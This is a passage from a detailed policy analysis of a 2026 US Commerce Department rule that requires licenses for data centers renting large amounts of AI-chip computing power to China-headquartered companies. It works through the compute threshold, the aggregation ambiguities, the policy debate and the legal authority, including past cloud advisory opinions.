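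The license requirement generally applies regardless of the customer's purpose, which is the main difference from the May 2025 policy statement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the control by the danger that advanced models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but the requirement doesn't depend on the customer planning any of these. BIS refers to "training or running" advanced models, so a company that rents chips only to answer its users' questions can count toward the threshold.

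**Knowledge.** The license requirement applies only if whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips knows at the time that they will go into such a data center. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from evidence that a company ignored facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A seller who is told that a Shanghai laboratory has reserved most of a new data center therefore has knowledge even if the contract names only the Malaysian owner. Because the requirement depends on knowledge of the facts, that seller needs a license even without having heard of section 744.24.

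Sellers and data centers must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. These checks are broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company is headquartered. For example, a Chinese investor's minority stake in a Thai company should show up in the checks but would not by itself make the Thai company a covered customer.

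In the Malaysian example, suppose the buyer of the thousand H100s tells the seller that a Chinese developer will rent them all. The seller then has the required knowledge and needs a license under section 744.24 before shipping. If the buyer expects only Malaysian and Japanese customers, that section does not require a license, but the seller still needs one under a separate part of the rule because Malaysia is now a restricted destination. India is not on the new list, so for a data center there, whether the seller needs a license would depend on whether it knows of Chinese customers.

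### The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP

The rule applies to "significant" computing power, which Morrison Foerster and Wiley both report as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. "Aggregate" means adding up the scores of the individual chips. An H100 scores 15,832, so the number of H100s at the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore provide covered companies with up to 757 H100s without exceeding the threshold. The Chinese developer's thousand H100s in Malaysia total 15,832,000, about a third more than the threshold. Renting 758 H100s, just enough to exceed it, would cost about $13.3 million a year at $2 an hour per chip.

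The number of chips falls as chips become more powerful. These figures use the makers' published dense speeds.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

TPP measures speed, so estimating how large a model a customer could train at the threshold means converting the score into operations per second and multiplying by time. Developers have commonly trained large models with 16-bit numbers, so the conversion is to divide TPP by 16. For an H100, this gives 989.5 trillion operations per second, and 758 H100s have a combined peak of about 7.5 × 10^17. The other chips in the table give the same total because it takes more of the slower chips to reach the threshold.

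Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A utilization of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the year's work is:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

That is roughly 10^25, the amount of training computation above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training in 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, could bring the total closer to 2 × 10^25.

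A company that stayed under the threshold could still train a model the size of V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but training would take longer and leave no rented chips for experiments. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 described a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. That cluster would score about 32.4 million, nearly three times the threshold. However, the official training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which 757 chips working just as efficiently could complete in about five months.

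This amount of computing is too small to train the largest models. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used more than 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. A training run of that size would take over a decade at 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year.

TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental does not affect the calculation. As the law firms describe the rule, a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, even though the second customer gets several hundred times as much computing.

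### One customer or all of them

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each covered customer separately or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's description of section 744.24 refers to computing power provided "to or for an entity" headquartered in a covered place, but its summary of the same control refers to "companies". Wiley uses the singular, while Morrison Foerster uses the plural. The word "aggregate" does not settle the question, since it could simply mean that a data center must add up its chips.

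Suppose a data center rents 700 H100s to each of twelve unrelated Chinese companies. Each customer uses about 11.1 million TPP, so the data center needs no license if customers are counted separately. Their combined use is about 133 million TPP, eleven times the threshold.

BIS says it wants to prevent companies from training advanced models, which supports counting each company's chips separately, since twelve firms with 700 chips each could not train such models the way one firm with 8,400 could. But a separate count would be easy to evade, because a developer could spread a large rental across several companies with no visible connection. The plural wording in the summary and the focus on what a data center supplies make a combined count somewhat more likely. A combined count is also the safer assumption for a data center. BIS can resolve the question after the comment period.

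On either reading, the threshold applies to the computing power that covered customers receive. A data center with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese companies is therefore below it.

According to Morrison Foerster, the section requires a license for covered items that will be used in a data center that exceeds the threshold. Read literally, this includes new chips for a French bank in the same building, as well as those for Chinese customers. The firm suggests that operators consider serving covered customers from separate facilities, which would keep other customers' chips out of the licensing process.

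### Linked data centers

Section 744.24 also applies when a customer's chips total more than 12,000,000 TPP across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips between two such sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that the operator has connected so closely that they pool their hardware, divide up work and copy data as if they were one facility.

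If a Chinese developer rents 500 H100s at a site in Malaysia and 500 at a site in Indonesia, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP. The two sites count together and exceed the threshold if the operator runs them as one system and moves jobs between them, but each stays below the threshold if the operator runs them independently.

The test concerns how the sites work together, so common ownership alone does not seem to satisfy it. Large cloud companies' data centers routinely copy data to each other and shift work when one site is busy, so such a company might have to add up its covered customers across a whole region.

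The rule is harder to apply to a customer that splits its rentals among unconnected providers. If three independent data centers each rent 700 H100s to the same developer, they supply 33.2 million TPP in total, but none exceeds the threshold alone. The developer would struggle to train one large model across the three sites, because the chips constantly exchange results during training and long-distance connections are much slower than those inside a building. But it could easily use the chips for separate experiments or to run a finished model for its users.

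### When a data center changes its customers

Much of the rule's effect comes from how it treats chips already abroad. If a data center begins to provide more than the threshold amount to covered companies after the original export, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a license.

BIS classifies this change as a new in-country transfer because providing large amounts of computing power to covered companies is a distinct end use under section 744.24. The statutory basis for this interpretation is contested, as is BIS's suggestion that some past deployments already needed licenses.

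The company that now holds the chips has this obligation even if it took no part in the original purchase. For example, a data center that bought them second-hand from another Malaysian firm has the same obligation as one that ordered them from Nvidia's distributor.

In the Malaysian example, suppose the buyer really planned to serve local customers and the seller shipped the chips lawfully. Six months later, demand is weak and a Chinese developer offers to rent all thousand chips. The seller has done nothing wrong, because it lacked the required knowledge at the time of the sale. But the data center must get a license before it provides more than 757 of the chips.

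The same applies to gradual growth. A data center whose Chinese customers use 600 H100s can add 157 more without a license. If it counts all covered customers together, it has to track their combined use, including rentals through resellers, whenever it signs a contract or a customer expands its use.

### The loss of the de minimis exemption

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if controlled US-origin components make up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for shipments to a few heavily sanctioned countries. This spares foreign manufacturers from seeking a US license over a minor American part.

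The exemption is not available under section 744.24. Suppose a Malaysian manufacturer builds a $50 million prefabricated computing hall containing $10 million of US-origin AI chips. The chips account for 20% of the value, so the hall would ordinarily be exempt. Morrison Foerster explains that the new section has a "see-through" effect: the chips remain covered after someone builds them into a foreign product, and a reexporter cannot rely on the exemption if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the restricted use.

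This change makes no difference for many AI chips, because they are made in Taiwan and are subject to the EAR as foreign products of US technology. The November rule keeps the worldwide scope of that separate provision. Removing the de minimis exemption rules out the remaining argument, that a US-origin chip is no longer controlled once it is part of a larger foreign system.

### License review and the exception for recommender systems

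BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. This is more lenient than its policy on shipping chips above the H200 class to China, where it presumes denial. A Chinese developer could therefore have a better chance of renting B200s in India under a license than of having them delivered to Shanghai. BIS's press release describes the rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access and physical shipment, but the two still differ in this respect.

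The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products, videos or posts to show each user. Online retailers and social media companies run this software on AI chips because it must rank a huge number of items for millions of people at once. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese shopping company could rent 2,000 H100s abroad to recommend clothes without its provider needing a license under section 744.24.

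The exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, and the same chip can run a recommender system or train a language model. Suppose the shopping company rents another 500 H100s for a chatbot. If recommender work does not count toward the threshold, the company uses 7.9 million TPP and stays below it. If any other work makes all 2,500 chips count, it uses 39.6 million. BIS's summary does not address mixed use, and a provider may have trouble seeing what a customer runs on rented servers. The exception could be large because several of China's biggest technology companies run both recommender systems and AI laboratories.

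### Data centers that already serve Chinese companies

Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold amount when BIS published the rule must obtain a license to continue. If they don't have one by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, they "face future export restrictions". An application still pending on that date would not satisfy this wording. A data center that first exceeds the threshold after publication must obtain its license in advance.

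The threatened consequence is unusual because it concerns the data center's future supply of chips. BIS could instead have stated that continuing without a license is a violation subject to fines. Losing access to American chips could be more serious than a fine that BIS would have to collect abroad if a company wants to expand or replace old hardware, but a company that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose.

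BIS placed its statement about recommender systems directly after the 90-day requirement, which suggests that the exception covers existing services too. If so, a data center that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese social network for recommendations would not have to apply. Morrison Foerster treats the relationship between the two provisions as a question that needs analysis.

A savings clause gives certain shipments already in transit when the rule took effect a shorter period of 30 days to arrive under the earlier rules, subject to conditions.

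The Commerce Department also plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export-control system. It may also add foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily ban them from receiving exports.

### The rule's other provisions

The rule sets a separate license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees an elevated risk of diversion there, and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries. The exemption for US-headquartered companies applies only to this requirement, so an American cloud provider in Malaysia still needs a license under section 744.24 if it exceeds the threshold. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*,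 2025), including its control on the weights of certain advanced models.

The November rule also tightens controls on chip manufacturing. Since early 2025, chip factories and packaging companies have had to presume that many advanced chips they handle are 3A090 data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer or its parent company is in a restricted country. The change is meant to stop a company that cannot buy or rent enough controlled chips from designing its own and having a foreign factory make them.

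## The main positions on controlling remote access

Few people in Washington publicly defend letting Chinese developers rent chips they may not buy, so most of the argument is about how to restrict such rentals. Supporters of the House-passed bill want Congress to give BIS explicit power over them, while the Trump administration has relied on BIS's existing powers. A smaller group, mainly from the chip and cloud industries, opposes broad controls of any kind because they would mean losing customers and influence. These camps overlap. For example, Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, cosponsored the 2026 bill and later welcomed the November rule.

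### The case for a statute

Supporters of the bill point out that the chip controls are meant to limit what a company can do with the chips. A developer in Shanghai can train the same model on rented chips in Malaysia as on chips it owns. They argue that any good reason the government has for refusing to let the developer buy the chips also applies to renting them.

Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told Congress that "physical export controls" do not cover remote access and that this gives China "a real tool to sidestep" them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Republicans made the same argument in the January 2026 floor debate.

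FDD Action makes the argument most fully in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement published in June. According to the group, entities controlled by the Chinese Communist Party have already used American cloud platforms to train and run AI models, so controls on shipments are not enough. It wants the government to prohibit such access, make cloud providers verify their customers and establish clear authority to enforce both.

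FDD Action also stated that BIS had no authority to require a license when "bad actors" train models on controlled chips remotely. That was too strong even in June, because BIS had claimed a limited version of that authority in May 2025. It claimed a much wider version in November 2026. Supporters can still argue that BIS is interpreting the law too broadly.

They also want a law that outlasts any one administration. A new administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, for example. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then in November suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

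The Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On the day BIS released the remote-access rule, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, ABC News reports. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," Trump added, "and I understand both sides of it."

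The durability argument is weaker for this bill than for statutes in general. Because the bill leaves every restriction to BIS, a president who wanted calm relations with China could leave the power unused or withdraw any rule based on it. Congress can write firmer laws. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would itself ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

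A statute would be clearer. The owner of a Malaysian data center could easily read ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer and not realize that it covers a new rental contract for chips that never leave their racks. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". A company facing such a claim must either give up a customer or risk that BIS is right. If the law explicitly allowed BIS to require licenses for remote access, companies would only have to check whether it had done so.

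The bill's other clear advantage is that it covers chips inside the United States. The November rule's end-use control applies only abroad, so the developer in Shanghai could avoid it by moving its rental from Malaysia to Virginia. That result is odd if what matters is how the chips are used. The bill would let BIS treat the two rentals alike.

Congress was working on remote access before the rule came out and has continued since. Days before the rule, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026), a Reuters report, listed the Remote Access Security Act among at least four chip bills that lawmakers were pressing colleagues to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus" on limiting China's access. Faisal reports that remote-access language was still in the defense package in early December, so congressional leaders evidently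 did not think the rule had made legislation unnecessary.

Moolenaar's position is less clear. In his statement in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he calls the rule "an important step" and does not mention the bill he cosponsored. "Step" implies that more should follow, but the title suggests that nothing more is needed, and defenders of the rule can quote the title.

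### The case for existing authority

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not mention the bill when it announced the rule, so the case for relying on existing authority has to be inferred from officials' stated reasons and the rule's design. BIS presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. On this view, BIS needs no new mandate, because Congress has already told it to keep advanced chips from strengthening certain countries, and renting the chips is just a newer way to use them.

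**Speed.** The House first passed a remote-access bill in September 2024, but no such bill had become law 26 months later. BIS released its rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Johnson explains that BIS issued it as an interim final rule, relying on ECRA's exemption from advance notice and comment.

Speed is especially important because customers can act on a warning. Reuters reported in mid-November, in an article carried by The Korea Times, that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad because they feared Washington would tighten the rules. Such companies have plenty of time to sign contracts if a bill spends two years in Congress, but much less if a rule is issued unannounced, although this rule gives existing services 90 days to obtain a license.

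Because BIS writes detailed regulations, it can set a threshold below which no one needs a license. AI companies commonly rent H100s in servers of eight, which have 8 × 15,832, or about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the rule's threshold. A small Chinese company that rents one server, or even ten, is far below the limit if BIS counts each customer separately. Customers based in France or India do not count toward the threshold unless they have a parent company in a covered country. The administration can thus claim to have restricted large-scale AI development while leaving most of the cloud business alone.

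That approach follows from its criticism of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, promised in May 2025 to share American AI "with trusted foreign countries around the world" while keeping it from adversaries, as quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions and trade risks, observed at the time that BIS was focusing more narrowly on China's access.

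The legal method was not entirely new either. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that BIS's policy on AI training that month emphasized existing controls in Part 744 of the EAR, where BIS later put the November control.

BIS can also change a rule when companies find a way around it. Its first chip controls, in October 2022, applied only to chips that exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, whose slower connections put them outside the controls. BIS dropped the connection-speed test a year later. Congress would have found it hard to amend a statute that quickly, but the year's delay still gave Chinese companies time to buy many of these chips.

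The bill's supporters reasonably reply that it would keep all of these advantages. BIS would still write the thresholds, issue rules without advance notice and revise them. The bill would only give those rules a firmer legal basis and let them cover American data centers. Relying on existing authority is better only if the legal basis is already firm or if BIS should not have the wider power.

Moving quickly also has drawbacks. According to the American Action Forum, a nonprofit that Johnson cites, agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. BIS left basic points unsettled, including whether a data center must add up the computing power of all its Chinese customers. Taking public comments before issuing the rule would probably have exposed that problem before anyone had to comply. The comment period closes only 29 days before existing data centers must have their licenses.

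The law firms that analyzed the rule have been more cautious about it than the administration. Morrison Foerster wrote that some of the rule's changes were unexpected and "will have major implications for a broad set of industries". The firm advised companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS combines linked data centers. BIS's response to those comments will test the claim that it can correct its rules quickly.

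### The case against broad control

No one argued against the 2026 bill in the House debate, so the case against broad control comes mostly from companies and researchers discussing related measures. They argue that broad control would burden ordinary cloud services, drive customers to foreign providers, and give up influence over customers who would otherwise depend on American providers.

The concern about ordinary services applies mainly to the bill, because it is broad. BIS would be unlikely to require a license for a French hospital's patient database, but a company signing a five-year cloud contract has to consider what BIS might do before the contract ends.

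To apply a rule on foreign persons, providers would also need to find out who is logging in, where they are, and their citizenship or corporate structure. An AI-generated summary of Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) lists higher compliance costs and privacy worries among the industry's expectations.

A dispute over BIS's 2025 ownership rule, which required exporters to trace who owned their customers, illustrates this objection. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, which represents technology firms, warned that American companies would end up "chasing ownership records" when the administration wanted them to move fast on AI. An executive at Exiger, a supply-chain company, disagreed, saying that industry had expected the rule and that it gave companies necessary clarity. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) quotes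 both. The November rule's due-diligence requirement calls for similar research.

Supporters of the bill answer that BIS already has equally broad power over exports and leaves most of them unrestricted. Defenders of the November rule have an easier answer, because a service far below the threshold does not need a license. But neither answer removes the burden of checking, because a provider has to examine its customers to know that few of them are Chinese.

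### Lost customers

If buyers can go elsewhere, export controls can cost a country's companies sales without denying the buyers anything. One fear about controlling remote access is that foreign cloud customers will choose a provider that asks fewer questions and cannot lose its permission to serve them. American providers would then have less revenue to spend on new data centers, and software developers abroad would have less reason to write for American chips.

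Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud provider Oracle, made this argument against the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, warning that it would push much of the world toward Chinese technology. Nvidia also opposed the rule. BIS later adopted much of the criticism, saying in a statement quoted by Kharon that the rule would have "undermined U.S. diplomatic relations with dozens of countries" by treating them as second-tier. The administration therefore accepts the argument about lost customers in principle and disputes only how far it applies to a measure aimed at China.

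A customer gains little by leaving an American provider for a foreign one that also uses Nvidia chips. Both the bill and the November rule apply based on the chip, regardless of who owns the data center. A Chinese developer that moves a thousand H100s' worth of work from an American company's site in Malaysia to a local company's site there is subject to the same license requirement. To avoid it legally, the developer needs a provider whose chips are outside US jurisdiction.

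Such chips are hard to find. BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone using Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative, might be violating US rules, because they were probably made with American technology. BIS has little chance of enforcing that warning inside China, so the Chinese government and Chinese companies can largely ignore it, but a company elsewhere, such as a bank in Brazil, may not want to take the risk.

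The worry about lost customers is more serious for two other groups. Some customers may leave because they expect foreign providers to ignore the rules, so those losses depend on how well BIS enforces the rules. Others with no connection to China may leave to avoid the paperwork or the risk of a future restriction. The November rule gives this second group little reason to leave. The bill could give them more, depending on how BIS used it.

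As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang made a broader version of the argument about chip sales in May 2025, when he called the export controls a failure that had cost Nvidia much of its Chinese market and spurred Chinese competitors. The same reasoning could apply to rentals, since a developer who rents Nvidia chips keeps writing software for them. But the Chinese government has its own reasons to replace American chips. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for their market. If the government is already pushing customers away from Nvidia, a US restriction on rentals may change less than Huang's argument implies.

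### What renting leaves in American hands

Opponents of a ban also argue that renting out chips is safer than selling them. A seller loses control of the chips at delivery, whereas a cloud provider keeps the hardware, knows how much of it each customer uses and can disconnect anyone. Under a ban, they argue, providers would lose both that control and the business.

The debate over remote access dates from the first year of the chip controls. In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published a two-part series on policy options for cloud access to advanced chips. That October, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require providers to verify large AI customers. They wrote that regulating digital access allows more precise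 control than limiting chip purchases, because regulators could set how much computing power a customer gets and suspend its access at any time.

How much control remains depends on who owns the chips. Suppose relations with China collapse while the Shanghai developer is using a thousand H100s.

| Where the developer gets its computing | Who can stop the work | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
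| Its own chips in Shanghai | No one in the United States | The chips and every model trained on them |
| A Malaysian company's data center | The Malaysian company, perhaps under US pressure | Models it has already downloaded |
| An American company's data center | The American company, voluntarily or under a US legal order | Models it has already downloaded |

The comparison makes the administration's policy look inconsistent. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider licenses for sending H200s to China, where no American can switch them off. The November rule requires a license before a data center in Malaysia can rent out more than 757 of the same chips, which the data center could disconnect in minutes. BIS can reply that it reviews both case by case, but an opponent of the rule would say the rental deserves the easier review.

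The argument's main weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that disconnecting a customer stops its future work but does not recover a model it has already trained. In the earlier example, the developer needed the chips for only two months, so it could have downloaded the weights and stopped renting before the US government decided to act. The threat of disconnection works better against a company that rents continuously, for example to answer its users' questions or to train one model after another.

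American influence is also weaker when the provider is foreign. In a joint statement with the Justice Department, the Commerce Department said it had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and its agents checked Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police the following month. ABC News reports that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. The case concerns suspected smuggling, so it is weak evidence of how well BIS can monitor legal rentals. But Washington was not getting much useful visibility from a provider it suspected of sending chips to China.

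Egan and Heim's argument supports regulation. A provider can see a customer's account, but the government learns about it only if the provider volunteers the information or the law requires its disclosure. Without a legal basis, officials can likewise only ask a provider to disconnect a paying customer. Verification, reporting and the power to order a cutoff would all help the government make use of the provider's control of the hardware. The 2026 bill would help to supply them.

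The disagreement is therefore over whether to deny access or license it. BIS could approve a Chinese company's rental if the provider agrees to report how many chips the company uses and to stop service on request. That would preserve most of the advantages opponents of a ban describe. The November rule leaves room for such licenses, and a future rule under the bill could too. FDD Action wants to prohibit adversaries' access, which would end both the rentals and the influence that comes with them.

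### Industry's changing position

Chip makers' and cloud providers' interests differ. Restrictions on chip exports reduce Nvidia's sales but can leave more chips for American cloud companies. Restrictions on rentals directly reduce the number of customers those companies can serve.

The division was visible in the 2025 fight over the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to offer scarce AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the bill, while Amazon and Microsoft supported it, according to The Wall Street Journal. Lawmakers left it out of that year's defense bill (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill*, 2025).

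Nvidia's influence has since declined. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Moolenaar said that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). Faisal reports that at a Senate hearing in December, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked why Huang now appeared to support it.

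Public resistance continues. The day after BIS released its rule, former Representative Todd Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for a defense bill without measures that would harm the AI chip industry. But the scandal changed the politics much more than it changed the evidence. Whatever Huang's motives were, the arguments about lost customers and American influence are no stronger or weaker than before he resigned.

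### The questions that divide them

The three positions rest on different answers to four questions:

- **Does ECRA already let BIS require licenses for rentals?** If it does, the bill's main contribution is to cover data centers in the United States and computing below the current chip thresholds. If it does not, a central part of the November rule lacks a legal basis and Congress would have to act.
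- **How much do Chinese developers depend on rented American chips?** The more they depend on them, the more a restriction would slow them down, and the more influence the United States would have by continuing to rent to them under license.
- **Which users and services would each measure reach?** The objection about ordinary cloud services is strong if a measure covers routine business computing and weak if it covers only very large AI clusters.
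- **Can providers and BIS enforce the controls?** If providers cannot tell who their customers are, or foreign providers can safely ignore BIS, the companies that comply will lose business to those that do not.

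## Whether the Commerce Department already has the authority

BIS's authority over rented chips depends on where the chips are. BIS can clearly require a license when a seller is about to ship chips to a foreign data center. Its authority is open to dispute once the chips are abroad and the data center takes on Chinese customers, and it has very little authority over chips that never leave the United States.

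### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

An advisory opinion is a written answer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to someone who asks how the Export Administration Regulations apply to a particular activity. BIS has published three on cloud computing, and all three were still on its public list, *Advisory Opinions*, in May 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote the first for a company that asked about customers who store data on a provider's machines or run "pre-determined programs" there. The company asked five questions:

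1. Is supplying computing capacity subject to the EAR? BIS answered no, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. Sending the customer controlled software or non-public technical instructions would still be an export.
2. Do the controls on US persons' activities apply? Yes. A US provider needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist missile programs in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons programs anywhere.
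3. Is the provider the exporter of data that a customer produces on its machines? No, because the customer gets the main benefit of sending the data abroad.
4. If BIS let a computer go abroad on condition that certain nationals not use it, does the condition still apply when the computer becomes part of a cloud? Yes, unless it is impossible to tell which machine a customer is using.
5. Must the provider ask about its customers' nationality? No, although it should consider a user's location if it knows the user is involved in certain missile work.

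The January 2011 opinion concerned cloud providers' own staff. BIS calls the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States a "deemed export". It concluded that a provider makes no deemed export when its foreign network administrators monitor technology that customers have stored, because the provider is not the exporter. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter, whether or not they also export anything. He added that BIS had not addressed the customer's liability. The opinion has little bearing on AI chips because it deals with information stored on the machines.

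The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covered people abroad who use a program on a US server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the user sends data to the program and gets processed data back. The encryption software in question needed a license for some foreign governments, but BIS concluded that those governments could use it in the cloud without one.

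Companies came to rely on these answers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) told clients that BIS had found that cloud services were not subject to US export controls. Wise (2026), a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, writes that cloud companies have built their compliance operations on that understanding for nearly twenty years. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that BIS had not broadly regulated "mere remote access" before the 2026 bill.

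### Limits of the opinions

As Latham & Watkins point out, the opinions are specific to their facts and were not a complete set of rules for the cloud. BIS warned in 2009 that any departure from the facts before it could change its answer. The provider in that case did not see what its customers ran, and its customers used a shifting pool of machines. By contrast, a developer that reserves a thousand H100s loads its own code onto machines that the operator can identify individually.

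The opinions also concern the service, but a license requirement can apply to the hardware instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* addresses whether an item or an activity is subject to the regulations. Renting out a chip may fall outside the regulations while the chip itself remains subject to them. None of the three opinions addresses whether a new cloud customer changes the end use of the provider's hardware.

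BIS's fourth answer in 2009 even supports the November rule. It concerned a license exception that let exporters ship powerful computers to many countries but barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or remotely. BIS said the restriction still applied when the buyer used the computer to provide a service the EAR did not cover. It exempted pooled systems only because no one could tell which machine a customer was using, a problem that does not arise with a reserved cluster.

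BIS has long had the power to limit remote use as a condition of export. When a seller ships chips to Malaysia knowing that a Chinese developer will rent them, the shipment is an ordinary export or reexport, and BIS can require a license because of how the chips will be used. This part of the November rule would probably remain valid even if a court decided that renting chips is never a transfer.

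### Whether a rental is an in-country transfer

For chips already abroad, BIS relies on the definition of in-country transfer, which has changed since BIS issued the opinions. An older version, reproduced in the University of Washington's *Transfer*, defined it as the "shipment, transmission, or release" of an item from one person to another within a foreign country, which could not cover a chip that stayed in its rack.

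In June 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted its current definition of "transfer (in-country)", which is a "change in end use or end user" that occurs "within the same foreign country", with an exception that does not concern chips. Two years later Congress put nearly identical words into the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), and they are still in the U.S. Code. A chip no longer has to move or change owners for a transfer to occur, so the fact that a rented chip stays where it is does not settle whether renting it out counts as a transfer.

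**End user.** ECRA does not define "end user", but the EAR do. In the version that UA Little Rock reproduces, the end user is the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, not a "forwarding agent or intermediary". The developer in Shanghai ultimately uses the thousand H100s, since only its programs run on them, but it never receives them. The Malaysian company bought the chips, keeps them running and earns its income from them, so it is much more than an intermediary such as a freight forwarder.

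The case for calling the customer an end user is stronger when the customer reserves whole servers for years, which resembles a lease, than when it buys an hour on a shared machine. Neither the statute nor the definition sets a cutoff between the two.

Treating cloud customers as end users would also have wide effects, because many license requirements depend on who the end user is, including those for companies on the Entity List. A listed company that hosted its website on American-made servers in Malaysia could become the end user of those servers, and the host would need a license. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2009 advice that providers need not ask about nationality. In 2014 BIS referred to the foreign governments using cloud software as "government end users", but it still found no export or reexport, and it did not discuss in-country transfers.

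**End use.** BIS has a better argument here, and section 744.24 depends on it. The EAR describe end use in terms of how the "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of a shipment, intends to use the goods. In the example this is the Malaysian data center, so the argument does not require the developer to receive the chips. It depends on whether the data center uses them differently when it starts renting to Chinese companies.

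An item's end use can change even if its owner does not. Suppose a machine shop in Malaysia buys an American milling machine to make car parts and later starts making missile parts on it. The machine has neither moved nor changed owners, but its end use is plainly different. BIS can argue that a data center changes its end use in the same way when it begins supplying large amounts of computing power to companies that are barred from buying the chips.

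One reply is that the machine shop changed its product, while the data center still runs calculations for paying customers, as it did before. On this view, BIS has written a rule about customers but labeled it a rule about use. Some existing controls do blur the two. BIS's rules on military end uses distinguish between a garage's work on an army truck and on a civilian one, even though the work is much the same. But the garage is at least maintaining military equipment, whereas Section 744.24 depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing is involved, whatever the customer does with it, apart from recommender systems.

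The words "within the same foreign country" are also ambiguous. The Malaysian rental to a developer in Shanghai qualifies if the words describe where the chip is, but not if the old and new users must both be in that country. The end-use argument avoids this problem too, because the data center that changes its use of the chips is in Malaysia throughout.

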